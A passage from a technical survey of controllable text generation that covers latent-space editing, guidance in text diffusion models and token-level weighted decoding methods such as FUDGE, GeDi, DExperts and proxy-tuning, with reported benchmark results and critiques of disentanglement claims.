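Samanta, Agarwal and Ganguly (2020), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Controlled Text Generation*, re-tested the method. It reversed the sentiment of 94 per cent of Yelp reviews, 82 per cent of Amazon reviews and 66 per cent of film reviews. They attribute the lower figure for film reviews to a third, neutral class, since the method is designed to switch between two. Word overlap with the original was high only at moderate strengths. At the strongest negative setting, a sentence praising a restaurant's fried rice and egg rolls became "the house too way and egg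 should?".

A model can also learn the movement in advance. *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier designs that do this. Plug and Play trains a small feedforward network to turn z into the edited vector, while the autoencoder stays fixed. PPVAE adds a small VAE for each condition to a large general one. After training, such a mapping needs one pass per sentence instead of repeated gradient steps, but each new attribute needs its own training.

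### Sampling from the region where attributes hold

A single edited vector gives a single starting point for the decoder. To produce varied text with several attributes, one can describe the whole region of suitable latent vectors and sample from it. LatentOps, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, uses

p(z, a) ∝ p(z) exp(−E(a|z)), with E(a|z) = Σ_i λ_i E_i(a_i|z)

Each E_i, called an energy, is the negative logarithm of a classifier's probability for attribute i. When every λ_i is 1, this is Bayes' rule applied to latent vectors instead of texts. One adds an attribute by adding its energy to the sum.

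For sampling, they adapt an equation from diffusion models, which turn data gradually into noise and learn to reverse the process. Time t runs backwards from T (pure noise) to 0, and β(t) sets the speed:

dz = −½ β(t) [z + ∇_z ln p(z, a)] dt

The prior is a standard normal distribution, so its contribution to the gradient is −z, which cancels the z in front of it. What remains is

dz = ½ β(t) ∇_z E(a|z) dt

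Since dt is negative, z moves towards lower energy, where the classifiers are more confident. LatentOps therefore resembles the gradient edits above, except that a numerical solver sets the step sizes. The equation has no term that pulls z back towards ordinary sentences, so the starting point and the limited running time have to keep z in a region that decodes well. The equation also uses the same classifiers at every t, even though a noisier vector carries less information about the final vector's attributes, so the samples only approximately follow the intended distribution.

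Liu and colleagues start from a sentence's own latent vector when rewriting it. To write new text, they start from vectors produced by a small network that imitates the encoder's output, because random draws from the prior didn't always decode into coherent text. They then add slight noise to the resulting vector and select the best of several variants. For rewriting, they select partly by word overlap with the original, which accounts for some of the content that LatentOps keeps.

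LatentOps used GPT-2 Large as its decoder, with most weights unchanged, and sentiment and tense classifiers trained on 200 examples per class. When asked to control sentiment, tense and formality together, it produced new sentences with the requested sentiment 97 per cent of the time, the requested tense 92 per cent and the requested formality 93 per cent. Yang and Klein's FUDGE, which adjusts next-token scores, reached 67, 64 and 62 per cent. LatentOps's sentences had a perplexity of 25.8, close to the 24.5 of sentences written by people. FUDGE's had a lower perplexity, 11.5, but were less varied. LatentOps took 5.5 seconds to write 150 sentences and FUDGE took 36, while PPLM, which runs gradient steps on a model's hidden activations for every token, took 53 minutes.

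Making several edits in a row shows how entangled the attributes are. Liu and colleagues started with formal, positive Yelp sentences, made them informal, then made them negative, and then put them in the present tense.

| Edits so far | Informal | Negative | Present tense | BLEU with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | 85% | 7% | 7% | 64.2 |
| Informal, negative | 75% | 92% | 7% | 42.1 |
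| Informal, negative, present | 61% | 83% | 74% | 20.7 |

Each edit partly undid the earlier ones. BLEU would have fallen anyway, because a new tense requires new verb forms, but changing a few verbs can't easily account for a drop from 64 to 21.

Classifier gradients can also get stuck at points where no small step improves the score. Averaging the vectors of two attributes has a different weakness: if the region for an attribute is shaped like a crescent, the point halfway between its tips lies outside it. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) avoids both problems by first transforming the space. Its method, PriorControl (the Prior CTG of Lorandi and Belz's comparison), trains a normalizing flow F, an invertible neural network that maps each latent vector z to a new vector u = F(z). The training objective makes the vectors for each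 attribute a follow a normal distribution with its own mean μ_a and standard deviation σ_a:

p(z|a) = N(F(z); μ_a, σ_a²) · |det ∂F/∂z|

The determinant corrects for how much F stretches or compresses the space at that point. To generate a text with attribute a, one samples u = μ_a + s σ_a ε, where ε is standard normal noise and s sets the spread. One then maps u back to the latent space with z = F⁻¹(u) and gives z to the decoder. For several attributes, one samples u around a weighted average of their means.

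The determinant at a given point is the same for every attribute, so if u is more probable under "positive" than under "negative", the corresponding z is too. The paper also proves that points with an attribute in the new space keep it in the latent space, but it counts a point as having an attribute whenever the attribute's density at that point is above zero. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so every point qualifies. The proof therefore guarantees little, and the support for the method comes from its measured results.

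When continuing 35 short prompts, PriorControl produced the requested sentiment in 97.1 per cent of texts and the requested topic in 95.9 per cent, compared with 91.1 and 69.4 per cent for LatentOps, at similar perplexity. LatentOps was better at avoiding toxicity, with 94.6 per cent against 90.7. Lorandi and Belz's re-test of PriorControl was a little less favourable, at 92.6 per cent for sentiment. Reducing the spread s from 1 to 0 raised the success rate for positive text from 78.7 to 99.9 per cent and cut perplexity from 85.0 to 34.3, but a measure of variety based on distinct n-grams fell from 64.9 to 49.9. The flow needs balanced data, with 2,500 to 5,000 examples per attribute, and fits poorly with only a few. These tests involved only new text, so they do not show whether PriorControl can rewrite a sentence and keep its content.

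### Accuracy and content in sentiment transfer

Rewriting systems need separate scores for sentiment and content, because a stock phrase such as "great food" can have perfect sentiment and keep none of the original content. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) compared a range of systems on Yelp sentences that people had rewritten with the opposite sentiment. BLEU in this table measures overlap with the human versions.

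| System | Accuracy | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence, unchanged | 13% | 30.6 | 40.6 |
| Adversarial, one decoder with a style embedding | 18% | 16.7 | 56.1 |
| Adversarial, a decoder for each style | 52% | 11.3 | 90.1 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 72% | 6.8 | 53.0 |
| Rule-based | 73% | 22.3 | 118.7 |
| Retrieval of an existing sentence | 81% | 1.3 | 7.4 |
| Reserved code (Hu and colleagues' method) | 85% | 20.6 | 232.0 |
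| Back-translation, most accurate setting | 87% | 14.6 | 26.2 |
| Back-translation, middle setting | 85% | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Back-translation, most literal setting | 74% | 31.2 | 49.8 |

The unchanged sentences score 30.6 because the human writers altered only a few words, and only one system scores higher. The reserved code does well on accuracy and BLEU but has by far the highest perplexity. The cross-aligned autoencoder, which learns a latent space shared by both sentiments, keeps very little of the original content. These results support the complaint in *IMaT* (2019) that editing in latent space loses content and produces ungrammatical sentences, at least for the systems of the time.

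Samanta and colleagues measured 70 per cent accuracy for the reserved code on Yelp, compared with 85 per cent in another study, and found little overlap between its output and the original sentences. For the review about fried rice and egg rolls, the reserved code produced "bar tender and professional" at the most positive setting. The two studies used different classifiers and possibly different implementations.

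Human judgement provides a rough upper limit. In Subramanian and colleagues' study, judges agreed with the intended sentiment in 81 per cent of the human rewrites and 70 per cent of those by back-translation. A system that scores well above 81 per cent with an automatic classifier isn't necessarily better than a person, because its output may just contain more obvious cue words. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off when changing sentiment and tense together, with BLEU measured against the original. LatentOps achieved the intended sentiment in 95 per cent of cases with a BLEU score of 37.1, and FUDGE in 36 per cent with a score of 56.5.

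### Whether attribute and content can be separated

Many of these systems rely on disentanglement, which in this literature can mean either that z contains no information about the attribute or that changing the attribute leaves everything else unchanged. Researchers use adversarial training to try to achieve the first, hoping that the second will follow. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) describes an alternative based on information theory, which reduces an upper bound on the information that the content and style vectors share while keeping enough information about the sentence.

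Subramanian and colleagues tested whether adversarial training removes the attribute. They trained an autoencoder against a discriminator with increasing weight on the adversarial loss. Then they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the discriminator, on the encoder's output.

| Weight of the adversarial loss | Discriminator during training | Fresh classifier afterwards |
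|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

At the highest weight, the discriminator's accuracy was close to chance, but the fresh classifier still recovered the sentiment 85 per cent of the time. This is probably because the encoder is trained only against the current discriminator, and can keep that discriminator's accuracy low by continually changing how it represents sentiment. Once the encoder stops changing, a new classifier can learn the final representation. Chance-level accuracy in the discriminator therefore doesn't show that the attribute has been removed, and earlier claims of disentanglement based on it are weak.

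Subramanian and colleagues also argued that controlling an attribute doesn't require separating it from the content. Their system leaves the sentiment in z and uses back-translation to train the decoder to override it. The model rewrites a review x with attribute y into a version x̃ with a different attribute, then learns to recover x from x̃ and y. On full Yelp reviews, adding adversarial training lowered accuracy from 87 to 86 per cent and BLEU with the original, a measure of preserved content, from 54.5 to 45.5. Removing back-translation reduced BLEU much more, to 32.8. The experiment doesn't show that a truly disentangled vector would be useless, since adversarial training had not produced one, and Subramanian and colleagues say they don't consider such representations undesirable.

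Samanta and colleagues responded with a compromise, DE-VAE. It keeps an entangled vector for decoding and uses a normalizing flow to connect it to a second vector that reserves one coordinate for sentiment. A user changes that coordinate, and the inverse flow computes the corresponding entangled vector. On Yelp, 84 per cent of rewrites had the opposite sentiment, and word overlap with the originals stayed high at every setting. When the researchers replaced the flow with two ordinary networks that only approximately inverted each other, the figure fell to 58 per cent and the sentences drifted far from the originals. The range of control was modest, since the average sentiment of rewritten positive Yelp reviews differed by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 between the most negative and most positive settings.

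As evidence of separation, they report that a classifier using only the sentiment coordinate was right 85 per cent of the time on Yelp, compared with 52 per cent for one using the next most informative coordinate. But many coordinates that are almost useless individually can still reveal sentiment together, and comparing single coordinates doesn't rule this out. Applying the test that Subramanian and colleagues used on adversarial training would require a classifier that uses all the remaining coordinates at once.

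For some attributes, separating the attribute completely from the content may not be a sensible goal. When Subramanian and colleagues' system changed the author's gender, "Gotta say that beard makes you look like a Viking" became a remark about hair and a mermaid. The beard is part of the content and also a clue to gender. Sentiment has the same problem, since "delicious" praises a dish and also indicates that the review is about food. The evidence suggests that systems can change an attribute while keeping much of the content, but no one in this dispute has shown that the latent vector contains one without the other.

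### Guidance in text diffusion models

All the methods so far compress a sentence into one vector, edit it and decode it. A diffusion language model makes it possible to edit many times while the text is taking shape. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, represent a sentence as a sequence of word vectors, x₀. During training, noise gradually destroys this sequence:

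x_t = √(1 − β_t) x_{t−1} + √β_t ε

where β_t sets the amount of noise at step t and ε is a normal random draw. The model learns to undo these steps. To write a sentence, it starts from pure noise x_T, removes a little noise at a time and finally replaces each vector with the most probable word. Rounding to words caused errors at first, because the vectors often ended up between words. Training the model to predict the final word vectors at every step helped, as did moving each prediction to the nearest real word during generation.

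Guidance adds an edit after each denoising step. A classifier trained on noisy vectors estimates whether the finished sentence will meet the requirement c, and the system changes x_{t−1} to increase

λ ln p(x_{t−1} | x_t) + ln p(c | x_{t−1})

The first term keeps the vectors probable under the diffusion model and the second favours the attribute, so a larger λ here weakens control. Diffusion-LM takes three gradient steps on this sum per denoising step, so over 200 denoising steps a sentence undergoes 600 edits, each affecting all its words at once. The model can repair an awkward edit at the next denoising step, whereas the decoder in LatentOps receives only the final vector.

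This suits requirements that involve the whole sentence. The models compared below were trained on 50,000 restaurant reviews. The figures are success rates, except for the parse tree (a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure), where the score measures partial agreement.

| Requirement | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given fact, such as Japanese food | 69.9 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
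| A sequence of parts of speech | 27.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| A parse tree | 17.9 | 86.0 | 76.4 |
| A phrase type at a given position | 54.2 | 93.8 | 54.4 |
| Length, within two words | 46.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

FUDGE writes from left to right, so one wrong word early on can make a grammatical pattern unreachable. Diffusion-LM can still adjust the words on both sides. When the text had to both mention a fact and match a parse tree, Diffusion-LM scored 69.8 on the first requirement and 74.8 on the second, compared with 61.7 and 15.4 for FUDGE, but its text was less fluent. As a plain language model, Diffusion-LM was worse than a left-to-right model of the same kind, and it generated text seven times more slowly even after the number of steps was reduced from 2,000 to 200.

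*SSD-LM* (2022) can use existing classifiers because it works with distributions over the vocabulary, unlike Diffusion-LM, which needs classifiers trained on its own noisy vectors. SSD-LM generates text in blocks, with diffusion inside each block.

Many later diffusion models corrupt the tokens themselves, for instance by masking them, and have no continuous word vectors to move. Guidance then changes the probabilities of tokens. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives the rule for going from a noisy sequence z_t to a cleaner one z_s with attribute y, where γ is the control strength and both sides are equal up to a constant:

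ln p_γ(z_s | z_t, y) = γ ln p(y | z_s, z_t) + ln p(z_s | z_t)

Normalizing this for one token means summing over the vocabulary. For a block of four tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the sum covers 10²⁰ combinations. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a shortcut that treats the tokens within a block as independent and multiplies their separate classifier scores, which requires only 400,000 evaluations. The shortcut can be inaccurate when words change each other's meaning. For example, "not" and "bad" may each look negative, although "not bad" is mild praise.

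Classifier-free guidance needs no classifier. Applying Bayes' rule to the classifier term gives

ln p_γ(z_s | z_t, y) = γ ln p(z_s | z_t, y) + (1 − γ) ln p(z_s | z_t)

again up to a constant. One network supplies both distributions, because training sometimes includes the attribute label and sometimes omits it. Suppose that the probabilities of "fine" and "superb" are 0.8 and 0.2 without the label and 0.6 and 0.4 with the label "positive". At γ = 1 the model uses the labelled probabilities. At γ = 2 it squares them and divides by the unlabelled ones, which gives 0.36 and 0.64 after normalization, so "superb" becomes the more likely word. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes the usual price of a higher strength, which is less varied output. The best strength may also change as the text takes shape, and *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* proposes learning a schedule for it instead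 of fixing one value.

Continuous diffusion has attracted new interest in 2026. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) reports that current continuous diffusion models already use classifier-free guidance, and presents a new method, probe guidance, as an efficient and reliable way to improve them.

Ordinary classifier guidance still struggles to produce text in exact formats. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) tests it on PLAID, a continuous diffusion model, with three classifiers that were reasonably good at telling valid from invalid text. With the best one, guidance raised the average classifier score from 0.4 to 0.6, but none of the outputs satisfied the JSON constraints. Diffusion-LM's grammatical control looks more successful partly because it is measured differently. Its 90 per cent score for parts of speech counts individual words, whereas a single misplaced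 bracket makes a whole JSON output invalid. If errors were independent, fewer than a quarter of Diffusion-LM's 14-word sentences would match the target pattern throughout.

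## Guiding each next word with a classifier or a second model

Weighted decoding works with an ordinary language model, whereas latent-vector methods need an autoencoder or a diffusion model built for the purpose. At every step, it multiplies the probability of each candidate token by a factor that favours the desired attribute, rescales the results to sum to one, and samples the next token from them. The factor can come from a classifier, a pair of other language models or a prediction of reward.

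### Bayes' rule for a single token

FUDGE, the system from the couplet test, uses a classifier. Write x_<t for the prefix (the text so far) and v for a candidate next token. Applied to a single token, Bayes' rule has the denominator p(a | x_<t), which is the same for every candidate, so

p(v | x_<t, a) ∝ p(a | x_<t, v) p(v | x_<t)

The classifier estimates the first factor on the right, and the base model supplies the second. Suppose a review begins "The service was" and should be negative.

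| Next word | Base probability | Classifier value | Product | Controlled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| quick | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| slow | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.62 |

Only the ratios between the classifier's values matter, so halving all three would change nothing. But if the classifier is overconfident and doubles the true log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), its values become 0.01, 0.06 and 0.99, and "slow" rises to 0.89. A miscalibrated classifier can thus strengthen the control even when the control strength setting stays the same.

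### Why the classifier has to look ahead

In this formula, a is a property of the finished text. A classifier that judged only the words so far would be useless for rhyme, because a line has no rhyme until its last word. All candidates for the earlier words would score the same, and by the end the line might have no room for a suitable word. Such a classifier would also mislead on sentiment, because "The film was not" sounds negative but may continue "bad at all".

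Yang and Klein train the classifier to predict the outcome from a partial text. They cut each labelled text after every token and give each prefix the label of the whole text. If 1,000 training reviews share a prefix and 300 of them are positive, the classifier minimizes its error by outputting 0.3. Strictly, the formula requires this share to be measured among the base model's own continuations of the prefix. The couplet and topic classifiers meet this condition because they were trained on 10 million texts generated by the base model, GPT-2 Medium. The formality classifier was trained on a separate collection of labelled sentences, so its values fit the formula less exactly.

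One of the couplets shows the benefit of looking ahead. The line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, FUDGE could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

For the couplets, Yang and Klein trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence ending and added their log-probabilities to the base model's logits. Adding them is correct if the three requirements are independent given the prefix, which is roughly true here. The table gives the results for the 154 sonnets.

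| System | Correct second lines | Grammaticality score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0% | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| PPLM (gradient edits to hidden activations) | 0% | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium | 21% | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| FUDGE | 44% | 0.44 | 70.9 |

FUDGE completed about 68 couplets correctly and the fine-tuned model about 32, a gap too large to attribute to chance. FUDGE had the highest perplexity of the four systems, although its grammaticality score matched the fine-tuned model's. PPLM's classifiers had to predict metre and rhyme from the base model's last hidden layer and performed very poorly, whereas FUDGE's classifiers used the text itself. The automatic checker accepted only a narrow range of lines and rejected 55 per cent of Shakespeare's own.

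In a topic test, Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with a simpler form of weighted decoding that adds a fixed bonus to a list of on-topic words, whereas FUDGE's classifier predicts whether each listed word will appear later. Human judges found 75 per cent of FUDGE's texts on topic and rated their fluency at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 49 per cent and 2.5 for the simpler method. The fixed bonus often made the model repeat the listed words. FUDGE, given the topic of space, wrote about "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" wasn't on the list, but it made the listed word "Earth" more likely to follow. Judges also found FUDGE's texts on topic more often than PPLM's, by 74 per cent to 45. FUDGE wrote all 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

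FUDGE had a smaller effect on translation from informal Spanish into formal English, where it raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.51 and BLEU from 17.0 to 18.0. Passing the translations through a separate style-transfer model raised formality to 0.96 but cut BLEU to 7.9, so most of the meaning was probably lost.

To save time, FUDGE runs the classifier only on the base model's 200 most probable tokens, which rules out all others however well they would suit the attribute. Yang and Klein acknowledge that FUDGE can't guarantee the text will have the attribute, because of this shortcut and the classifier's errors. The classifier also has to use the base model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

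### Language models as classifiers

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. They train a small language model on labelled texts, each with a code for its class at the start. During generation the small model reads the prefix twice, once with the code for the desired attribute a and once with the code for its opposite, ā. Each reading gives a probability for every possible next token. If the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these into a classification:

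p(a | x_<t, v) = p(x_<t, v | a) / [p(x_<t, v | a) + p(x_<t, v | ā)]

A model can predict text well and still separate the classes badly, so GeDi trains its small model with a loss that combines next-token prediction and classification. Like FUDGE, GeDi requires the small model and the base model to share a tokenizer.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, leave out the classification step. They fine-tune one small model, the expert, on text with the attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text with its opposite. With z for the base model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, the new distribution is

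softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where α is the control strength. Because adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, this is the same as

p̃(v | x_<t) ∝ p(v | x_<t) [p⁺(v | x_<t) / p⁻(v | x_<t)]^α

The quantity in brackets is a likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable the token is in text with the attribute than in text with its opposite. GeDi uses the same ratio. Call it ρ(v), and let R be the corresponding ratio for the whole prefix. Dividing the top and bottom of GeDi's formula by p(x_<t, v | ā) turns its factor into

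Rρ(v) / (1 + Rρ(v))

The difference is R, which DExperts leaves out. We can illustrate its effect with the base probabilities from the first table, assuming that the ratios for a negative review are 1/3 for "great", 1 for "quick" and 5 for "slow".

| Rule | great | quick | slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| DExperts, α = 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| DExperts, α = 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
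| GeDi, prefix 10% likely to be negative | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| GeDi, prefix 50% likely to be negative | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| GeDi, prefix 90% likely to be negative | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

GeDi's plain rule behaves almost like DExperts with α = 1 while the text still lacks the attribute, but hardly intervenes once the text clearly has it. DExperts steers with the same strength throughout. In practice, GeDi departs far from its plain rule because the recommended settings raise the classifier's probability to the power of 30. Yang and Klein also remark that GeDi relies on several heuristics.

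### Results on toxicity and sentiment

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on 10,000 harmless prompts that can still lead GPT-2 Large to generate toxic text. Each system generated 25 continuations per prompt, and the table shows how often an automatic classifier labeled at least one of them toxic. They ran PPLM on only 1,000 of the prompts because it was so slow.

| System | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
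|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small guides | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large guides | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.33 |

Guides with a sixth of the base model's parameters removed as much toxicity as guides as large as the base model, though the text was less fluent. Most of the reduction in toxicity comes from the contrast between the two guides. When the non-toxic expert generated the text alone, 46.4 per cent of prompts still led to a toxic continuation. Both guides were trained on online comments, so subtracting one from the other cancels their shared style and leaves mainly the difference in toxicity. Guides trained on only about 650 toxic comments, and as much non-toxic text,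 matched GeDi.

Human judges saw a smaller effect, rating DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than more toxic, probably because most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless. Liu and colleagues point out that the automatic classifier overestimates toxicity in text that mentions minorities. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from avoiding such mentions.

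Sentiment control depended heavily on the prompt. On neutral prompts, DExperts wrote positive continuations 94.5 per cent of the time and GeDi 86.0 per cent. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, these rates fell to 36.4 and 26.8 per cent. Using an anti-expert without an expert gave only 4.4 per cent on those prompts, so steering away from negative text is a poor way to produce positive text. These results used α = 3.2, which raised perplexity from 29 to 46. Liu and colleagues chose that value because higher ones reduced fluency further but added little control.

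The method is much less suited to rewriting. In a trial with an autoencoder as the base model, "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" became "A very nice restaurant". The guides' scores are based only on the output written so far, so they don't reflect whether it keeps the original content.

### Contrasting a strong model with a weak one

The two models in the ratio don't have to represent an attribute and its opposite. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, subtract the log-probabilities of a small model, the amateur, from those of a large one:

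score(v) = ln p_large(v | x_<t) − ln p_small(v | x_<t)

Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so a high score marks text that the large model considers likely and that has fewer of these faults. The method aims to improve text in general rather than give it a chosen attribute.

The score alone can favor nonsense and undervalue obvious choices, because it has no separate base-model term to keep the text plausible. In a passage about Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii, the nonsense token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio gave "NetMessage" the highest score. After "unic", both models gave the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the only sensible continuation scored almost zero. Li and colleagues therefore discard every token with less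 than a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model. This removes "NetMessage" and leaves only "orn" after "unic". DExperts similarly limits the choice to the base model's most probable tokens before applying its guides.

Human judges chose text from contrastive decoding as more coherent 2.6 times as often as text from top-p sampling. The contrastive text was somewhat less varied, but the gap narrowed when the large model grew from 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters.

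Wang and colleagues give a general formula for this family, softmax(z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻)), and list later versions that use one model with two inputs. Context-aware decoding contrasts the model's predictions with and without a supplied document, and ROSE contrasts its predictions under opposite prompts to make answers safer. The formula has the same form as classifier-free guidance in diffusion models, with γ = 1 + α.

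### Transferring fine-tuning from a small model to a large one

Proxy-tuning applies the DExperts formula to everything a model learns in fine-tuning. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) took the logits of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, subtracted those of the same model before chat training, and added the difference to the logits of an untuned 70-billion-parameter model.

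| Test | 70B untuned | 7B Chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School mathematics (accuracy) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, free answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

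On average, proxy-tuning closed 88 per cent of the gap between the untuned model and the directly tuned one, but in mathematics it closed only 53 per cent. On free answers to misleading questions, it did better than the directly tuned model. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that proxy-tuning may preserve knowledge better than changing the weights does. However, direct tuning had a clear lead on the multiple-choice version of the same test. Much of the gain in free answers may come from the style of the answers, since the tokens that proxy-tuning most often promoted began phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide".

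The formula can be rearranged as z⁺ + (z − z⁻). The tuned small model (z⁺) supplies the behaviour, and the difference between the untuned large and small models (z − z⁻) supplies the benefit of size. Size does not always help. With a 7-billion-parameter programming model as the expert, the proxy-tuned 70-billion model scored 70.7 and 50.6 on two coding tests, while the expert alone scored 68.9 and 53.6. Tuning the large model directly raised the scores to 89.2 and 67.6.

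A large enough ratio can promote tokens that the base model would almost never choose. Liu and colleagues trained an expert on mathematics answers that end with four hash signs and the result, and more than 99.7 per cent of the proxy-tuned models' answers followed that format. Proxy-tuning requires running three models at every step, though two can be small.

### Different tokenizers and closed models

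All these formulas combine scores token by token, which doesn't work if one model treats "world" as a single token and another splits it. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte. Every model can use the same 256 possible byte values, so their predictions can be combined even if their tokens differ.

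A model predicts poorly when the text it is given stops in mid-word. After "Hello wor", the model OLMo 2 gives the token "ld" a probability of only 0.0005, because its training text always contained " world" as one token. After "Hello" alone, it gives " world" a probability of 0.03. ByteSampler avoids this problem by listing the valid token sequences that begin with the bytes written so far, including those whose last token extends beyond them. It then adds up the probabilities of the sequences that share the same next byte. On English text, this predicted the next character correctly 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 29.5 per cent when the model was given the cut-off text directly.

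Hayase and colleagues used ByteSampler to proxy-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. The combined system reached 76.6 per cent accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 55.3 for the untuned Llama and 51.9 for the small tuned model. On a broad test of knowledge it reached 59.5 per cent, compared with 27.8 and 35.2. However, writing byte by byte takes several steps for each ordinary token, and the method works only with byte-pair encoding tokenizers, though most open models use them.

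Closed models are harder to guide, because their owners may release only a few of the scores. For GPT-3, Liu, Sap and colleagues could see the 100 most probable tokens at each step, which was enough for DExperts to reduce the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5 to 11.1 per cent. For GPT-3.5, Liu, Han and colleagues could see only five, and the service didn't allow them to continue a partly written answer, so they could adjust only single-token answers to multiple-choice questions about recent news. Accuracy rose only from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent, even though the small expert had trained on articles retrieved for those questions.

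### Rewards in place of attributes

A classifier's probability is one way to score a finished text. Reward-guided decoding allows any numerical score r(x), for instance a prediction of how highly people would rate an answer. The usual target is

p*(x) ∝ p(x) exp(r(x)/β)

where a smaller β means stronger control. Summing over all possible continuations, as for Bayes' rule, gives the rule for one token:

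p*(v | x_<t) ∝ p(v | x_<t) exp(V(x_<t, v)/β)

V(y) = β ln E[exp(r(x)/β) | x begins with y]

The value function V uses the text so far to predict how good the finished text will be. It plays the same role as FUDGE's classifier, and setting r(x) = β ln p(a|x) gives exactly FUDGE's rule.

V differs from the average reward because the target distribution concentrates on the best continuations. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another always leads to 0.5. Both average 0.5, but with β = 0.1 the first token has a value of 0.93. A value function trained to predict the average would give both tokens the same value. Critic-guided decoding, which *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) mentions as related to its own method, reweights the base model's distribution with a critic trained on rewards.

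Some recent systems score each step with a prompted language model instead of a trained value function. In *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026), this judge model rates candidate words from 0 to 1 for fairness and for fluency. The system can take the best of several candidates, or have the judge explain what is wrong with a word and then prompt the generating model for another. Neither procedure needs logits, so both work with closed models. Across four models and 200 prompts in English and Urdu, requesting revisions worked best and raised the average fairness score by up to 0.40.

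Part of this improvement follows from the design, because the same judge guides the choice of words and scores the result. The judge also scores the text so far without predicting the finished text, so a word that seems harmless when it appears can still lead to a stereotype.

Judging every word takes a lot of computation, and most words carry no bias. Raheem therefore first prompts the model for a yes or no on whether a word could reinforce a stereotype, and runs the full procedure only after a yes. GPT-4o-mini flagged 13 per cent of words, which kept the average computation near twice that of ordinary generation. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 flagged 95 per cent, so the check saved almost no computation.

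### Guides that are unsure

Raheem's check depends on the candidate word. CoGate depends on how confident the guide is. Hu and colleagues developed it for secure programming, where a small model trained on secure code guides a larger one. In the earlier method that they improve, CoSec+, the small model proposes a token v drawn from its own distribution S. With B for the base model's distribution, the system accepts the proposal if

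B(v) / S(v) > 0.3

and otherwise draws a token from the base model. When the guide gives its proposal a probability of 0.9, the base model has to give it at least 0.27. But suppose the guide has no idea what comes next and spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. Each then has a probability of 0.00002, and the system accepts any token to which the base model gives more than 0.000006. The less the guide knows, the more easily its proposals pass, and what passes is close to random.

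The other methods are less prone to this fault. A FUDGE classifier that gives every candidate the same value leaves the base distribution unchanged, and so do a DExperts expert and anti-expert whose predictions are equally uncertain. DExperts runs into trouble when only one of the two models makes uncertain predictions, or when their predictions differ by chance on unfamiliar text, because α then amplifies the difference.

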